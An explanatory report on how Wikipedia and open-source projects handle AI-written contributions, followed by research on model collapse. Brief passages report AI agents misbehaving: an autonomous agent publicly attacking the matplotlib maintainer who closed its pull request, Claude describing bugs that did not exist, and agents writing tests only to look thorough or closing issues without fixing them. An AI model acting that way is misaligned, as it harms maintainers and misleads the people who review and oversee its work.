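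The editor's next step depends on how much of the article is worth keeping. She can correct it, cut it down to the few sentences she can verify, or propose deletion. If the article is less than 90 days old, she can also move it out of the encyclopedia into draft space until someone fixes it.

Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia has also tried to catch some of this text before publication. When someone pastes a long enough passage into its visual editor, a feature called LLM Paste Check looks for hidden information showing that the passage came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. If it finds any, the contributor sees a warning and can either remove the passage or keep it and explain why. The check relies entirely on this hidden information, so it can't detect retyped text. It also can't show whether the sources support the passage.

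### When can an administrator delete a page at once?

Editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for a week. In August 2025 they adopted a speedy-deletion criterion, G15, that lets an administrator delete an obviously AI-generated page without that discussion. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that Wikipedia needs to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as people can produce it.

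G15 requires clear evidence that a machine generated the page and nobody properly reviewed it:

- **Leftover chatbot replies:** one example given by Slashdot is "Here is your Wikipedia article on".
- **Bad references:** the page cites works that do not exist, or works with no plausible connection to the subject, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.
- **Stray technical markup:** some chatbots leave their own code in the text they produce. The rule covered this by October 2026.

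The person proposing deletion must rule out innocent explanations, such as a typo or a dead link, and a single faulty citation is not enough to justify deletion. The page's creator can object on its discussion page. If the page has already been deleted, the creator can either ask the administrator to reconsider or request a formal review.

A high detector score does not meet the criterion. WikiProject AI Cleanup's reasons are the detectors' error rates and their trouble with paraphrased text, Wikipedia's formatting code and models they were not trained on. Some of these objections have weakened as detectors have improved, but a score also gives other people nothing to inspect. Anyone can check whether a chatbot's reply was left on the page or whether a cited book exists, but the creator of an article that scored 94% can only deny that AI wrote it.

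G15 is therefore fairly safe for innocent contributors, but it misses the most common fault. In Wiki Education's sample, about 12 of the 178 flagged articles cited nonexistent sources, while roughly ten times as many cited real sources that didn't support the text. Unless the articles in the second group had some other obvious sign of AI writing, an editor would have had to correct them or use the slower procedures.

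Nonsensical citations are not proof of AI use either. Polygnotus (2026), in *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, searched Wikipedia for the titles of the first 1,000 papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, then used an AI model to remove the plausible matches. Hundreds of articles remained, including one on the Arctic char, a fish, that cited a 1975 paper on lorazepam and sexual disorders. PubMed numbers its records from 1, so somebody who makes up a low number as a placeholder will get a link to a real but irrelevant paper.

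The editor Polygnotus blamed ChatGPT for these citations. Within hours, other editors found that one dated from 2019 and another from 2020, well before ChatGPT launched. One commenter had long suspected that some articles deleted under G15 for absurd sources were not written by AI, and asked whether that mattered. The distinction hardly matters for the encyclopedia, since the citations are useless whoever added them, but it does matter to contributors accused of using AI and to anyone who counts G15 deletions to measure AI writing.

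### What do the guidelines allow?

English Wikipedia's first guideline on AI-written articles, adopted on 24 November 2025, was two sentences long. As quoted by Willison (2025), it said that people should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch. It did not mention adding an AI-written section to an existing article.

In March 2026 Wikipedia editors voted 44 to 2 for a much broader guideline, which prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, with exceptions for copyediting and translation.

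Editors may ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, then review them and use some, as long as the model adds no content of its own. On 22 March the guideline called these corrections "refinements", but the version quoted five days later in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) had narrowed this to "basic copyedits". The guideline also warns that a model may change the meaning so that the sources no longer support the text. For example, an editor might write that Parliament passed the calendar act in 1751 and that the change took effect the next year. A model asked to tighten the sentence could return "Britain changed its calendar in 1751", which gives the wrong year for the change.

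Editors may also use a model to translate articles from other editions of Wikipedia, under a separate guideline. The finished article must reflect its sources fairly and cite a source for every claim that someone is likely to challenge. Translators may keep the raw output in their own workspace or in draft space while they work on it, but they must immediately tag it for review by someone skilled in both languages, to catch mistranslations. If the original article cites a book for a claim that isn't in it, even a perfect translation will repeat the error, so the translator has to check the sources too.

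The March guideline also protects people whose writing resembles a chatbot's, because editors need more than style to justify sanctions. It recommends checking whether the text follows the core content policies and looking at the contributor's recent edits, so editors often have to check content to enforce a rule about authorship.

Checking each edit is slow when one person has made hundreds. If checking an addition takes 20 minutes, 300 additions take 100 hours. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one. They can do this if the contributor is blocked for AI use, has become inactive, or admits to using AI and agrees to the clean-up, or if a noticeboard discussion supports it. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated, and a blocked contributor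 must have had time to appeal. Editors can also propose deleting articles written almost entirely by that person. If nobody objects within five days, an administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes the articles.

Anyone can restore the material, but only after checking it against its sources and taking responsibility for it. This reverses the usual burden, which falls on whoever wants to remove sourced text. Some sound paragraphs will disappear because nobody has time to check them. The alternative is to leave all the doubtful ones in place until somebody can spend 100 hours checking them.

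Editors have also blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that edited by itself from its own account. Like coding agents, Wikipedia-editing agents are harder to spot when they work through a person's account.

Other language editions make their own rules. The German edition banned AI-generated articles in February 2026, with exceptions for machine translation, research and finding errors, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The Ukrainian edition adopted a rule on AI in May. Chinese Wikipedia created a page for an AI clean-up project on 29 September, but the page was still a placeholder in October.

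### Did the rules reduce AI writing?

The fall in the Pangram estimates, from about 20% to 15–16%, can't be credited to the March guideline. The lower estimate dates from early 2026, so most or all of the fall probably happened before editors adopted that guideline. The November guideline is a more plausible cause because it dealt specifically with new articles. But the share was still about 20% at the end of 2025, and two estimates a few months apart aren't enough to separate the guideline's effect from that of other changes.

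Faster deletion could also have lowered the estimate without changing what people submit. Suppose contributors create 1,000 pages, 200 of them AI-written, and administrators delete 50 of the AI-written ones before anyone takes a sample. That leaves 150 AI-written pages out of 950, or 15.8% instead of 20%. Readers would benefit, but editors would still have had to deal with all 200.

Contributors may also have learned to rewrite chatbot text more thoroughly, which makes it harder to detect, or the mix of articles and drafts may have differed. Some of the fall could be chance. With 500 pages in each sample, for example, a drop from 20% to 15.5% would be just within the range of random variation. More convincing evidence would come from comparing monthly samples that include deleted pages with similar samples from an edition that did not change its rules at the same time.

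### Should Wikipedia use more AI?

Supporters of the ban mostly argue from verifiability. They say that if a chatbot adds footnotes that don't support its text, someone else has to check every paragraph, and that banning all such text is simpler than arguing over each paragraph. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told AFP in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem is still "very, very bad". *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wales would not let AI edit directly.

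Some supporters also want to preserve a record written by people. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". This argument would apply even if AI-written articles had perfect citations. Readers can check a chatbot's answer against Wikipedia, but if the same model wrote the article, the two will tend to share mistakes. Developers also train new models on Wikipedia. However, the record won't be purely human-written, because the guideline permits AI translation and editors can't identify all the unauthorized AI text.

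The case for using more AI is strongest where a person can check the result. An editor who knows both languages can correct a machine translation faster than she can write one, and many subjects have a good article in one language and none in another. But a careless translator can fill a small edition with errors that its few editors won't catch. Wales suggested that agents could tell editors about news on obscure subjects that they would otherwise miss. A bad suggestion would waste a few minutes of an editor's time but never appear in an article.

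New editors are a harder case. Someone who knows her town's history well but writes awkward English could use a chatbot to produce a readable article. The copyediting exception helps her only if she writes the text herself first. If she had checked every sentence against its source, the ban would exclude a good article, and Wiki Education's staff did not regard AI use as a problem in itself. But newcomers are also the least likely to know that a relevant-looking footnote isn't enough. Ross adds that editors, like code reviewers, can no longer use coherent writing to judge whom to trust.

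The 44 to 2 vote suggests near agreement, but only 46 people voted. In the German edition, almost two-thirds of participants supported the ban. The two votes were on different proposals, and neither shows what most editors think.

There is less disagreement about using AI to find mistakes. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares Wikipedia's text with the cited sources and flags citations that don't seem to match. Lebleu said it still makes errors, but it could save editors a lot of reading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and a tool catches 45 of them while wrongly flagging 95 good ones. About two-thirds of its flags are false alarms, but an editor who checks them all reads 140 sources instead of 1,000 and finds nearly all the unsupported citations.

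Such a tool needs access to the sources, which rules out many books and paywalled articles. Wunsch has noticed that chatbots tend to cite sources that are free online, so AI-written articles may be easier to check this way than articles by people who use libraries.

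## Which limits and review methods have projects tried, and do they work?

Wikipedia's editors mostly deal with AI-written text after it is published. Software projects can act earlier, because nothing enters the code until somebody merges it. In 2026 many projects limited who may send code and how much, made rules about AI, asked contributors for evidence, or used software for part of the reviewing. Few have measured the results, so much of the evidence comes from maintainers' own accounts.

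### Limiting open pull requests

GitHub (2026) began in February by giving projects two blunt ways to limit pull requests. They can turn pull requests off, which also hides existing ones, or let only people with write access (permission to change the code directly) open them. With the second option, everyone else can still read and comment.

In June, GitHub (2026) added a milder option that lets maintainers limit how many pull requests each contributor without write access can have open in a project at once. A contributor who reaches the limit can't open another until one is closed or merged. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Later that month, GitHub (2026) let projects restrict who can open issues. In August, it announced that an organization could set one pull request limit for all its projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

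Limits on open pull requests per person vary widely between projects. curl allows two. GRASS, a mapping program, allows 20 because Choinière wanted to protect against a sudden flood from one account without bothering regular contributors (*GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, 2026).

The published evidence that these limits work is thin. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, maintainers of three projects praise the feature, and one says it made his team want to review pull requests again. But GitHub chose these comments for a post promoting its own product, and the post gives no figures from before and after the limits were introduced.

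The design also has two gaps. A limit on open pull requests restricts how many a contributor can have waiting at once, but not how many they can send over time. If the calendar library's maintainer closes a bad pull request within a minute, its sender can open another a minute later. The limit also applies to each project separately, so someone who sends one pull request to each of 300 projects never reaches it. GitHub acknowledges the second gap and is looking at controls that would work across projects.

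### What happened at Apache DataFusion?

The best-documented case is Apache DataFusion, a database engine that Andrew Lamb helps maintain. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

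The maintainers allowed each contributor without write access at most three open pull requests, not counting drafts. They told AI agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight, and closed the ones that broke this rule more quickly. They also wrote a script to identify people who send unusually many pull requests, and became more willing to close those people's requests when they ignored comments or replied with clearly unedited AI output.

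The maintainers also moved the project's automated tests, which used to run on computing time that GitHub provides to its parent foundation. On some days in the autumn, tests waited more than seven hours to start. They now run in each contributor's own copy of the project, using that contributor's allowance, and the wait fell to minutes after the move.

The number of open pull requests, however, was still climbing on 1 December. It might have climbed faster without the limit, but there is no similar project without one to compare. A limit of three per person can't do much when the number of contributors rises, because each new contributor can open three more. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, most people whose pull requests maintainers labelled as slop had opened only one such pull request, so a limit of three would not have stopped them.

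Moving the tests worked better because contributors then had to supply the computing time that the project had been supplying for them, much as Hardin wanted polluters to pay for treating their waste. Lamb can't shift his own hours to contributors as easily, and he doesn't expect the flow of contributions to slow down.

### arXiv's cap on papers

arXiv, a website where scientists share papers without waiting for a journal, has tried limiting how many arrive. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send two new papers per calendar month and have three in progress at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and those led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

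In October submissions rose again, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose about 1%. Submissions had been growing by nearly 3% a month on average, so the cap may have slowed the growth slightly, but one month is too short to tell.

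A cap lowers the total only if a good share of the papers come from people who exceed it. Suppose 950 scientists submit one paper a month and 50 submit five, for a total of 1,200. A cap of two cuts this to 1,050. If the number of scientists who submit then grows by about 14%, the total returns to 1,200. The cap is also easy to get around because it applies only to the author who submits the paper. telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

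Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap in principle because it makes the amount of science people can share depend on how many hours volunteer moderators have, even if AI tools let a careful researcher finish good work faster. Rejected papers also count towards the monthly limit of two. The objection has some merit, since the cap treats a researcher's third paper of the month the same whether it is excellent or worthless. The objection matters less in software, where an open-source licence lets someone whose change is refused publish her own version.

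### Closing the project to outsiders

Some projects have stopped accepting outsiders' code. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes software for drawing on a shared canvas, announced that it would automatically close all pull requests from outside contributors. Its founder did not object to AI-written code, and his own team writes a lot of it. *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) describes pull requests that looked good and passed every test but solved problems the software didn't have.

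Ruiz traced some of the poor contributions to his own AI tool. When he noticed a small fault, he would type a few words and have Claude expand them into a full bug report. If the note was too vague, Claude sometimes described a bug that didn't exist. Strangers then gave these reports to their own agents, which produced fixes for the imaginary bugs. Ruiz's old notes had been just as poor, but this was obvious to readers, and nobody would have spent an evening writing code in response to "fix bug in sidebar". Nobody who knew the product well enough to see that the new reports made no sense had checked them before they reached the second AI tool.

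Ruiz concluded that if the code is the easy part, he may as well produce it himself and ask outsiders for bug reports and discussion instead. According to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026), Flue, a framework for building AI agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into a bug report or a discussion, so the project keeps the contributor's idea without having to review the code.

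The web browser Ladybird closed to outside code for a different reason. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) announced in June that only maintainers could submit code and that the project would close all open pull requests from outside contributors. Kling no longer takes a large patch as evidence of good faith, and an attacker may need only one well-hidden flaw in a browser. Ladybird also will not accept patches by email or in comments, to keep the old queue from reappearing there.

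Closing a project to outside code stops the pull requests, but none of these projects has published figures on other effects, such as how many outsiders still report bugs. Maintainers may also have to review more bug reports, because people can use AI to write those as easily as code, and accurate reports gave curl's maintainers their busiest year.

### Letting in people whom others trust

A project can also require a trusted maintainer to vouch for each newcomer before they can take part, as Mitchell Hashimoto's system, Vouch, does. GitHub compares Vouch to older schemes, including Advogato, an early website where programmers rated one another's standing. Hashimoto's own project, the terminal program Ghostty, has moved towards accepting code by invitation, after a discussion of the proposed change.

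Vouching saves reviewing time because a maintainer judges a person once instead of judging every pull request from scratch. It is less useful against a patient attacker like the one behind the XZ Utils backdoor, whom the maintainer would probably have vouched for. A trusted contributor may also submit a change without checking it. Maintainers still have to spend time getting to know newcomers.

### Rules about AI

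Other projects restrict what AI may do. Godot, an open-source game engine, has one of the stricter policies. Godot (2026) announced that people must write all substantial code, and that they may use AI only for minor jobs, such as completing a line or writing a search pattern, and must disclose it. The project automatically bans autonomous agents. Contributors also may not use AI to write messages to maintainers, but they may machine-translate their own writing.

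Godot's main argument, which open-source mentors also make, is that volunteers review partly to teach, and that nobody learns if a contributor only passes the reviewer's comments to a model.

Bans on AI-assisted contributions are unusual among popular projects. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, according to Rahman and colleagues. Of these policies, 78% permitted them, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

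A maintainer can't reliably enforce a ban, because the best detector of AI-written code misses about half the files that contain it. Like a disclosure rule, a ban can therefore mainly affect people who admit to using AI. Still, a written rule lets a maintainer close an obviously AI-written contribution without arguing about its quality, as maintainers in the study by Raskin and colleagues often did.

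The more common approach is to allow AI as long as the person who submits the code takes responsibility for it. This treats a model like any other tool. Maintainers need somebody who understands the change and will fix it if it breaks, and the rule only works if the submitter is that person.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh did not know who was running the agent. If a person had written the post, the project could have asked her to explain herself, and she would have had a reputation to lose. If the project had banned the agent's account, the owner could have set up another in a few minutes. A rule that makes submitters responsible for their code gives maintainers little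 protection if they can't find out who the submitter is.

### Asking contributors for evidence

A project can require evidence that code works, regardless of who or what wrote it. Baltes and colleagues propose requiring a test case that reproduces the bug for each bug report, and a regression test for each fix. The requirements would increase with the risk, so a spelling correction would need a sentence of explanation, while a change to the login code would need tests and a detailed account.

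They also suggest having a program run the regression test on the code before and after the fix. In the calendar library, the test might check how many days February 1900 had. The old code returns 29, so the test fails, and the corrected code returns 28, so it passes. A test that passes both times doesn't detect the bug and is no evidence that the fix works. This check takes seconds, needs no reviewer, and catches tests that an agent wrote merely to look thorough.

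It doesn't show that the fix is right in every case. The agent's faulty version, which leaves out the rule about years divisible by 400, also gives 28 days for February 1900 and would pass. A second technique, mutation testing, puts small deliberate errors in the new code and checks whether the tests fail. If the correct fix includes the rule about 400 but no test covers it, the tests will still pass when a mutation removes the rule, and the contributor will learn that she needs to test February 2000. If the rule was never in the code, mutation testing can't remove it, so someone who knows how the Gregorian calendar works still has to spot the omission.

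If the written evidence leaves doubts, a reviewer could ask the contributor to explain the changed lines and how the tests support them. Baltes and colleagues would normally reserve this walkthrough for first-time contributors and people whose earlier work had unexplained changes, because it takes both sides' time. The first penalty would be returning an incomplete contribution. Only repeated violations, such as lying about AI use, would lead to a limit on open pull requests or the loss of merge rights.

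These are proposals, and Baltes and colleagues ask projects to measure reviewing time and later defects before and after adopting them. The closest thing to a trial is Lamb's practice of requesting changes much more often. He asked one contributor to read the long AI-written comments in a pull request and put them into his or her own words. After a few rounds, the pull request shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and the shorter version showed clearly how the program's behaviour would change. Both improved, but Lamb had to read the long versions first.

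### What can a program check?

Automatic checks work best when somebody can state exactly what a correct result is. The leap-year rule fits in one sentence, so a program could check the library's answer against it for every year from 1583 to 9999 in less than a second. Even a thousand wrong versions would take almost none of the maintainer's time, because the program would reject them before she saw them, whether a person or a model had written them.

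Most questions in a review are less exact. Lamb often sees AI-written code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom instead of the cause. In one case, several people sent patches to DataFusion that each made a particular kind of database query work but introduced bugs that gave wrong answers elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began designing a general solution. Testing whether a query runs can't show that a project needs a general solution instead of more patches.

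The fixes for tldraw's imaginary bugs passed their tests because the tests checked whether the code did what the bug reports asked for, and the reports were wrong. Stricter automatic checks would therefore remove many careless contributions, but the ones left would take the most knowledge to judge.

### Do AI reviewers help?

An AI reviewer can comment on matters that no fixed test covers. Xu and colleagues studied GitHub's Copilot reviewer and found that maintainers who used it handled about 10% more pull requests. The number of pull requests from contributors rose sharply in the first month after a maintainer began using the tool, then returned to its earlier level and eventually fell below that of the comparison group. The pull requests also got smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines on average.

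Pull requests from bots kept rising, but this doesn't show that AI agents were replacing people, because nearly all of these bots follow fixed rules, for example to update dependencies. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they opened 1.7% of the pull requests.

Xu and colleagues think that quick feedback encouraged people to contribute at first, but that being judged by a machine later put them off. Maintainers may also have turned the tool on during a busy period that was about to end anyway. A fall in contributions isn't necessarily bad, since an overloaded maintainer would be glad to lose the careless ones. The tool's speed advantage shrank as pull requests got longer, so it helped least with the ones that take people the most time.

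Baltes and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer can also share the mistakes of the model that wrote the code. They would use AI for jobs that a person can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports or comparing a contributor's claims with the test results. A project should let a tool close contributions by itself only after measuring the tool's error rate there, including how many useful contributions it wrongly rejects. But at DataFusion, Lamb says, maintainers increasingly seem to approve pull requests just because a coding agent has approved them. He now tries to review approved pull requests again before anyone merges them.

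### Predicting which pull requests will be costly

Software could also sort the queue without evaluating the code. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* trained a model to predict which pull requests from AI agents would attract the most reviews and comments, using only information available at submission, such as their length and the types of file they change. When the model flagged 20% of pull requests, it caught 69% of those that attracted the most reviews and comments. If 200 of 1,000 pull requests were in that group, the model would flag 138 of them and 62 others, and miss the remaining 62.

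On pull requests newer than its training data, the model ranked a more demanding one above a less demanding one about 96% of the time. On projects that weren't in its training data, this fell to about 83%. Much of its accuracy comes from the size of the pull request. A model given only the number of changed lines scored 93% on the first test, but 65% on unfamiliar projects. The wording of the description was almost no help.

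A pull request that takes a lot of effort to review can still be a good one. A large reorganization of the code may be exactly what a project needs, and it will attract a lot of comments because people care about getting it right. To avoid penalizing such changes, the researchers suggest exceptions for pull requests linked to an existing issue, but tldraw's experience shows that an issue can be worthless too. The model also missed small changes that looked safe but stalled when a reviewer asked for something that required judgement. The model would be more useful for deciding who should review a pull request, and when, than for deciding whether to accept it.

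### Replacing outside contributors with the project's own agents

By late June 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests on AI SDK, its open-source toolkit for building AI applications. Vercel set up a team of agents in which one reproduces a reported bug, another writes a fix and a third reviews it, before a person decides whether to merge. Four weeks later, according to the company's figures in MacManus's article, the agents were writing 25–35% of the project's merged pull requests and closing 70–80% of issues.

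Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, says the advantage is trust. His team knows how its own agents are set up and which kinds of bug they have handled well in the past, but knows nothing about how a stranger used hers. This is a good argument, similar to the case for vouching, except that the project vouches for a tool. But the figures don't show whether the fixes lasted, and an agent can close an issue without solving the user's problem. Vercel also employs people to build and run such a system, and a volunteer project may not be able to do the same.

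Astro, a framework for building websites, uses AI agents to reproduce reported bugs and suggest fixes. The person who reported the bug tries the fix before a maintainer looks at it. She has a reason to test it properly, because she wants the bug gone. Fred Schott, who created Astro, says the project has far fewer open issues as a result. The check works for bugs that a user can see, but the reporter won't notice if the fix makes the code harder to maintain.

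### What would maintainers adopt?

Afroz and colleagues listed 11 measures based on interviews with 11 maintainers, then asked 229 people who work on open-source projects how likely they were to adopt each one. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" and the researchers' estimate of the effort involved.

| Measure | Likely to adopt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and scans | 73% | Low |
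| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unread | 71% | Low |
| Checking that contributors understand their change | 67% | Medium |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% | Low |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | 62% | Medium |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's purpose | 60% | Medium |
| Flagging risky submissions by account age, size or timing | 58% | Medium |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High |
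| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | 43% | High |
| Requiring verified identity or an endorsement | 39% | High |
| Sharing the sorting work among more people | 34% | High |

Support fell as effort rose, from more than 60% for every low-effort measure to less than half for every high-effort one. We would expect this from people who are short of time, and it is weak evidence of which measures work. Sharing the sorting work, the only measure that directly adds reviewers, came last, probably because few projects have anyone to share it with.

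### What happens to honest newcomers?

Afroz and colleagues worry that the measures that take the least effort do the most harm in the long run. Newcomers' first pull requests are often rough, so a rule that closes any pull request with warning signs will close theirs along with careless ones. Filters based on identity are even harder on newcomers, because they have no history to show. GitHub plans to let projects automatically exempt contributors from restrictions if they have an older account, belong to the right organization or have already had a pull request merged in the project. Someone who has sent careless code for years may qualify by account age, while a careful programmer who joined last week may not qualify at all. GitHub admits that restrictions can fall disproportionately on well-meaning first-time contributors, and has made the restrictions optional.

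A project that closes to strangers may lose little code, but it risks the larger loss that Afroz and colleagues warn about, of future maintainers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study from before AI coding tools in which casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. Suppose 100 strangers send the calendar library a pull request in a year, ten of them have checked their work, and one of the ten would eventually have become a maintainer. If the library closes to strangers, it avoids 90 unchecked pull requests but loses ten checked ones and a future maintainer. Even when a project stays open, rejection can discourage contributors. In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30% of people whose pull requests were not accepted said the experience had discouraged them.

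Afroz and colleagues prefer small tests of engagement that are easy for someone who has used the software but tedious for someone sending pull requests in bulk. A project might ask contributors why the change is needed or which other solutions they tried. They concede that nobody knows how soon AI agents will be able to give convincing answers.

Under Godot's new policy, contributors with three or fewer merged pull requests can still fix bugs and improve the documentation without asking, but they need permission before proposing a new feature or a major reorganization. This lets maintainers get to know newcomers through changes that are quick to review. But coding agents are also best at small, clearly defined fixes, so newcomers who follow the rule will send the kind of pull request that maintainers now have most reason to suspect.

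## Do models get worse when they are trained on AI-written material?

AI developers copy public code from sites such as GitHub, along with Wikipedia and much of the rest of the web, and train new models to predict it. Coding models are fluent largely because there is so much public code, but that code also exposes them to insecure coding practices, as *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) notes. Wikipedia is small compared with the web, but it is factual, covers a huge range of subjects and is free to reuse.

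If AI wrote some of this material, a new model learns partly from earlier models' output. Suppose the calendar library merges an agent's leap-year function. A company may train a model on that function next year, and the model may then write the leap-year function for another library. Baltes and colleagues point out that companies selling coding tools could create their own tragedy of the commons if their tools' output degrades the material they train on.

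The feared result is model collapse, in which models trained over successive generations on the output of earlier models lose variety or accuracy.

### The simplest case

Suppose a statistician measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to them. She throws the measurements away, draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. The curve's width depends on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

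A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable, therefore comes out slightly too narrow on average. With n samples:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100 samples per round, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With 10,000 samples per round, 99% would remain after the same number of rounds.

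If statisticians correct the estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the expected variance stays the same from round to round. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance falls to zero in the long run with probability 1, while the mean drifts from its true value. The average over many repetitions holds steady only because a few curves become very wide while most get narrower. With 100 samples in each round, a typical curve keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters in practice, because nobody can afford to train many series of language models and average them.

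### Why do rare cases vanish first?

If a case makes up a share q of the data, the chance that a sample of M items misses it is (1 − q)^M. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include a case that makes up a tenth of the data, but it has a 37% chance of missing one that makes up a thousandth. A model that copies the sample's proportions exactly gives the missing case a probability of zero, so no later generation can recover it.

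The leap-year rule has rare cases of this kind. Checking only whether a year is divisible by four gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a lot of software never needs the exceptions. If only a few training examples handle 1900 and 2100 correctly, a series of models could lose those exceptions early and still give the right answer for any date that most users try.

Real models also introduce errors of their own, and Shumailov and colleagues describe two causes. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or the training method may not find the best fit. Either problem can produce output that has no counterpart in the original data, and the next model learns it as if it were real.

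### The experiment behind the concern

Most of the public worry comes from a paper that Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model then generated the next 64. The researchers trained the next model on this generated text and continued this way for nine generations.

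The researchers tested each model on real Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations were trained only on model-generated text. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

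In the paper's best-known example, models continued a passage about who designed medieval church towers. The first model wrote a muddled paragraph about churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The models had not lost everything they learned, since even the worst averages were better than OPT-125m's score before it trained on the articles. The method was also a severe test, because it generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so removes some variety before the next round of training. With a penalty for repeated phrases, the models did even worse.

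### What if new data join the old?

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to all the earlier data, including the original data.

They could work out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round has T examples, with random noise of variance σ² in the answers. The first model learns from real answers, and each later model learns from answers that its predecessors generated. Write C for the first model's expected error, not counting the unavoidable noise:

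C = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

After k rounds, the expected error is:

- **If new data replace the old:** C × k
- **If new data join the old:** C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²), which never exceeds C × π²/6, or about 1.64C

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times as large as at the start if each new batch replaces the old data, but about 1.63 times as large if the batches accumulate. When they accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the data than the one before. The tenth batch, for example, makes up a tenth of the data when it arrives, so its noise has a tenth of the effect on the model and a hundredth of the effect on the squared error.

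Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. Their error on test stories rose when the data were replaced, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Having more data was not the whole explanation, because models trained on a growing pile of purely artificial stories still got worse, only more slowly. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset and not of human writing as such.)

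Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces. The generated faces still varied in major ways, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

### What counts as collapse?

Whether those face models collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Others look for vanishing variety, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of things that were never in the original data.

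In one experiment with an image model, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same chart as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. The definition of collapse also matters for the most pessimistic theoretical claim, by Dohmatob and colleagues, that collapse generally persists unless the AI-written share of the data shrinks towards zero. They count a lasting loss of accuracy as collapse even if the model never becomes useless.

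Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely, because the data already on the internet stays available after a model is trained. They also calculate that a simple version of the process would take trillions of models to lose all variety if the dataset were the size of the public web. That time grows in proportion to the amount of data. Rare cases would disappear much sooner, and they expect some of those losses, though they can't say how many or how fast.

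### Which assumptions fit the commons?

In open-source code and Wikipedia, AI-written material accumulates alongside human work much more than it replaces it. Git keeps a project's earlier code, Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, and people continue to write new material. But model developers train on a selection of what exists, and the AI-written share of that selection can grow.

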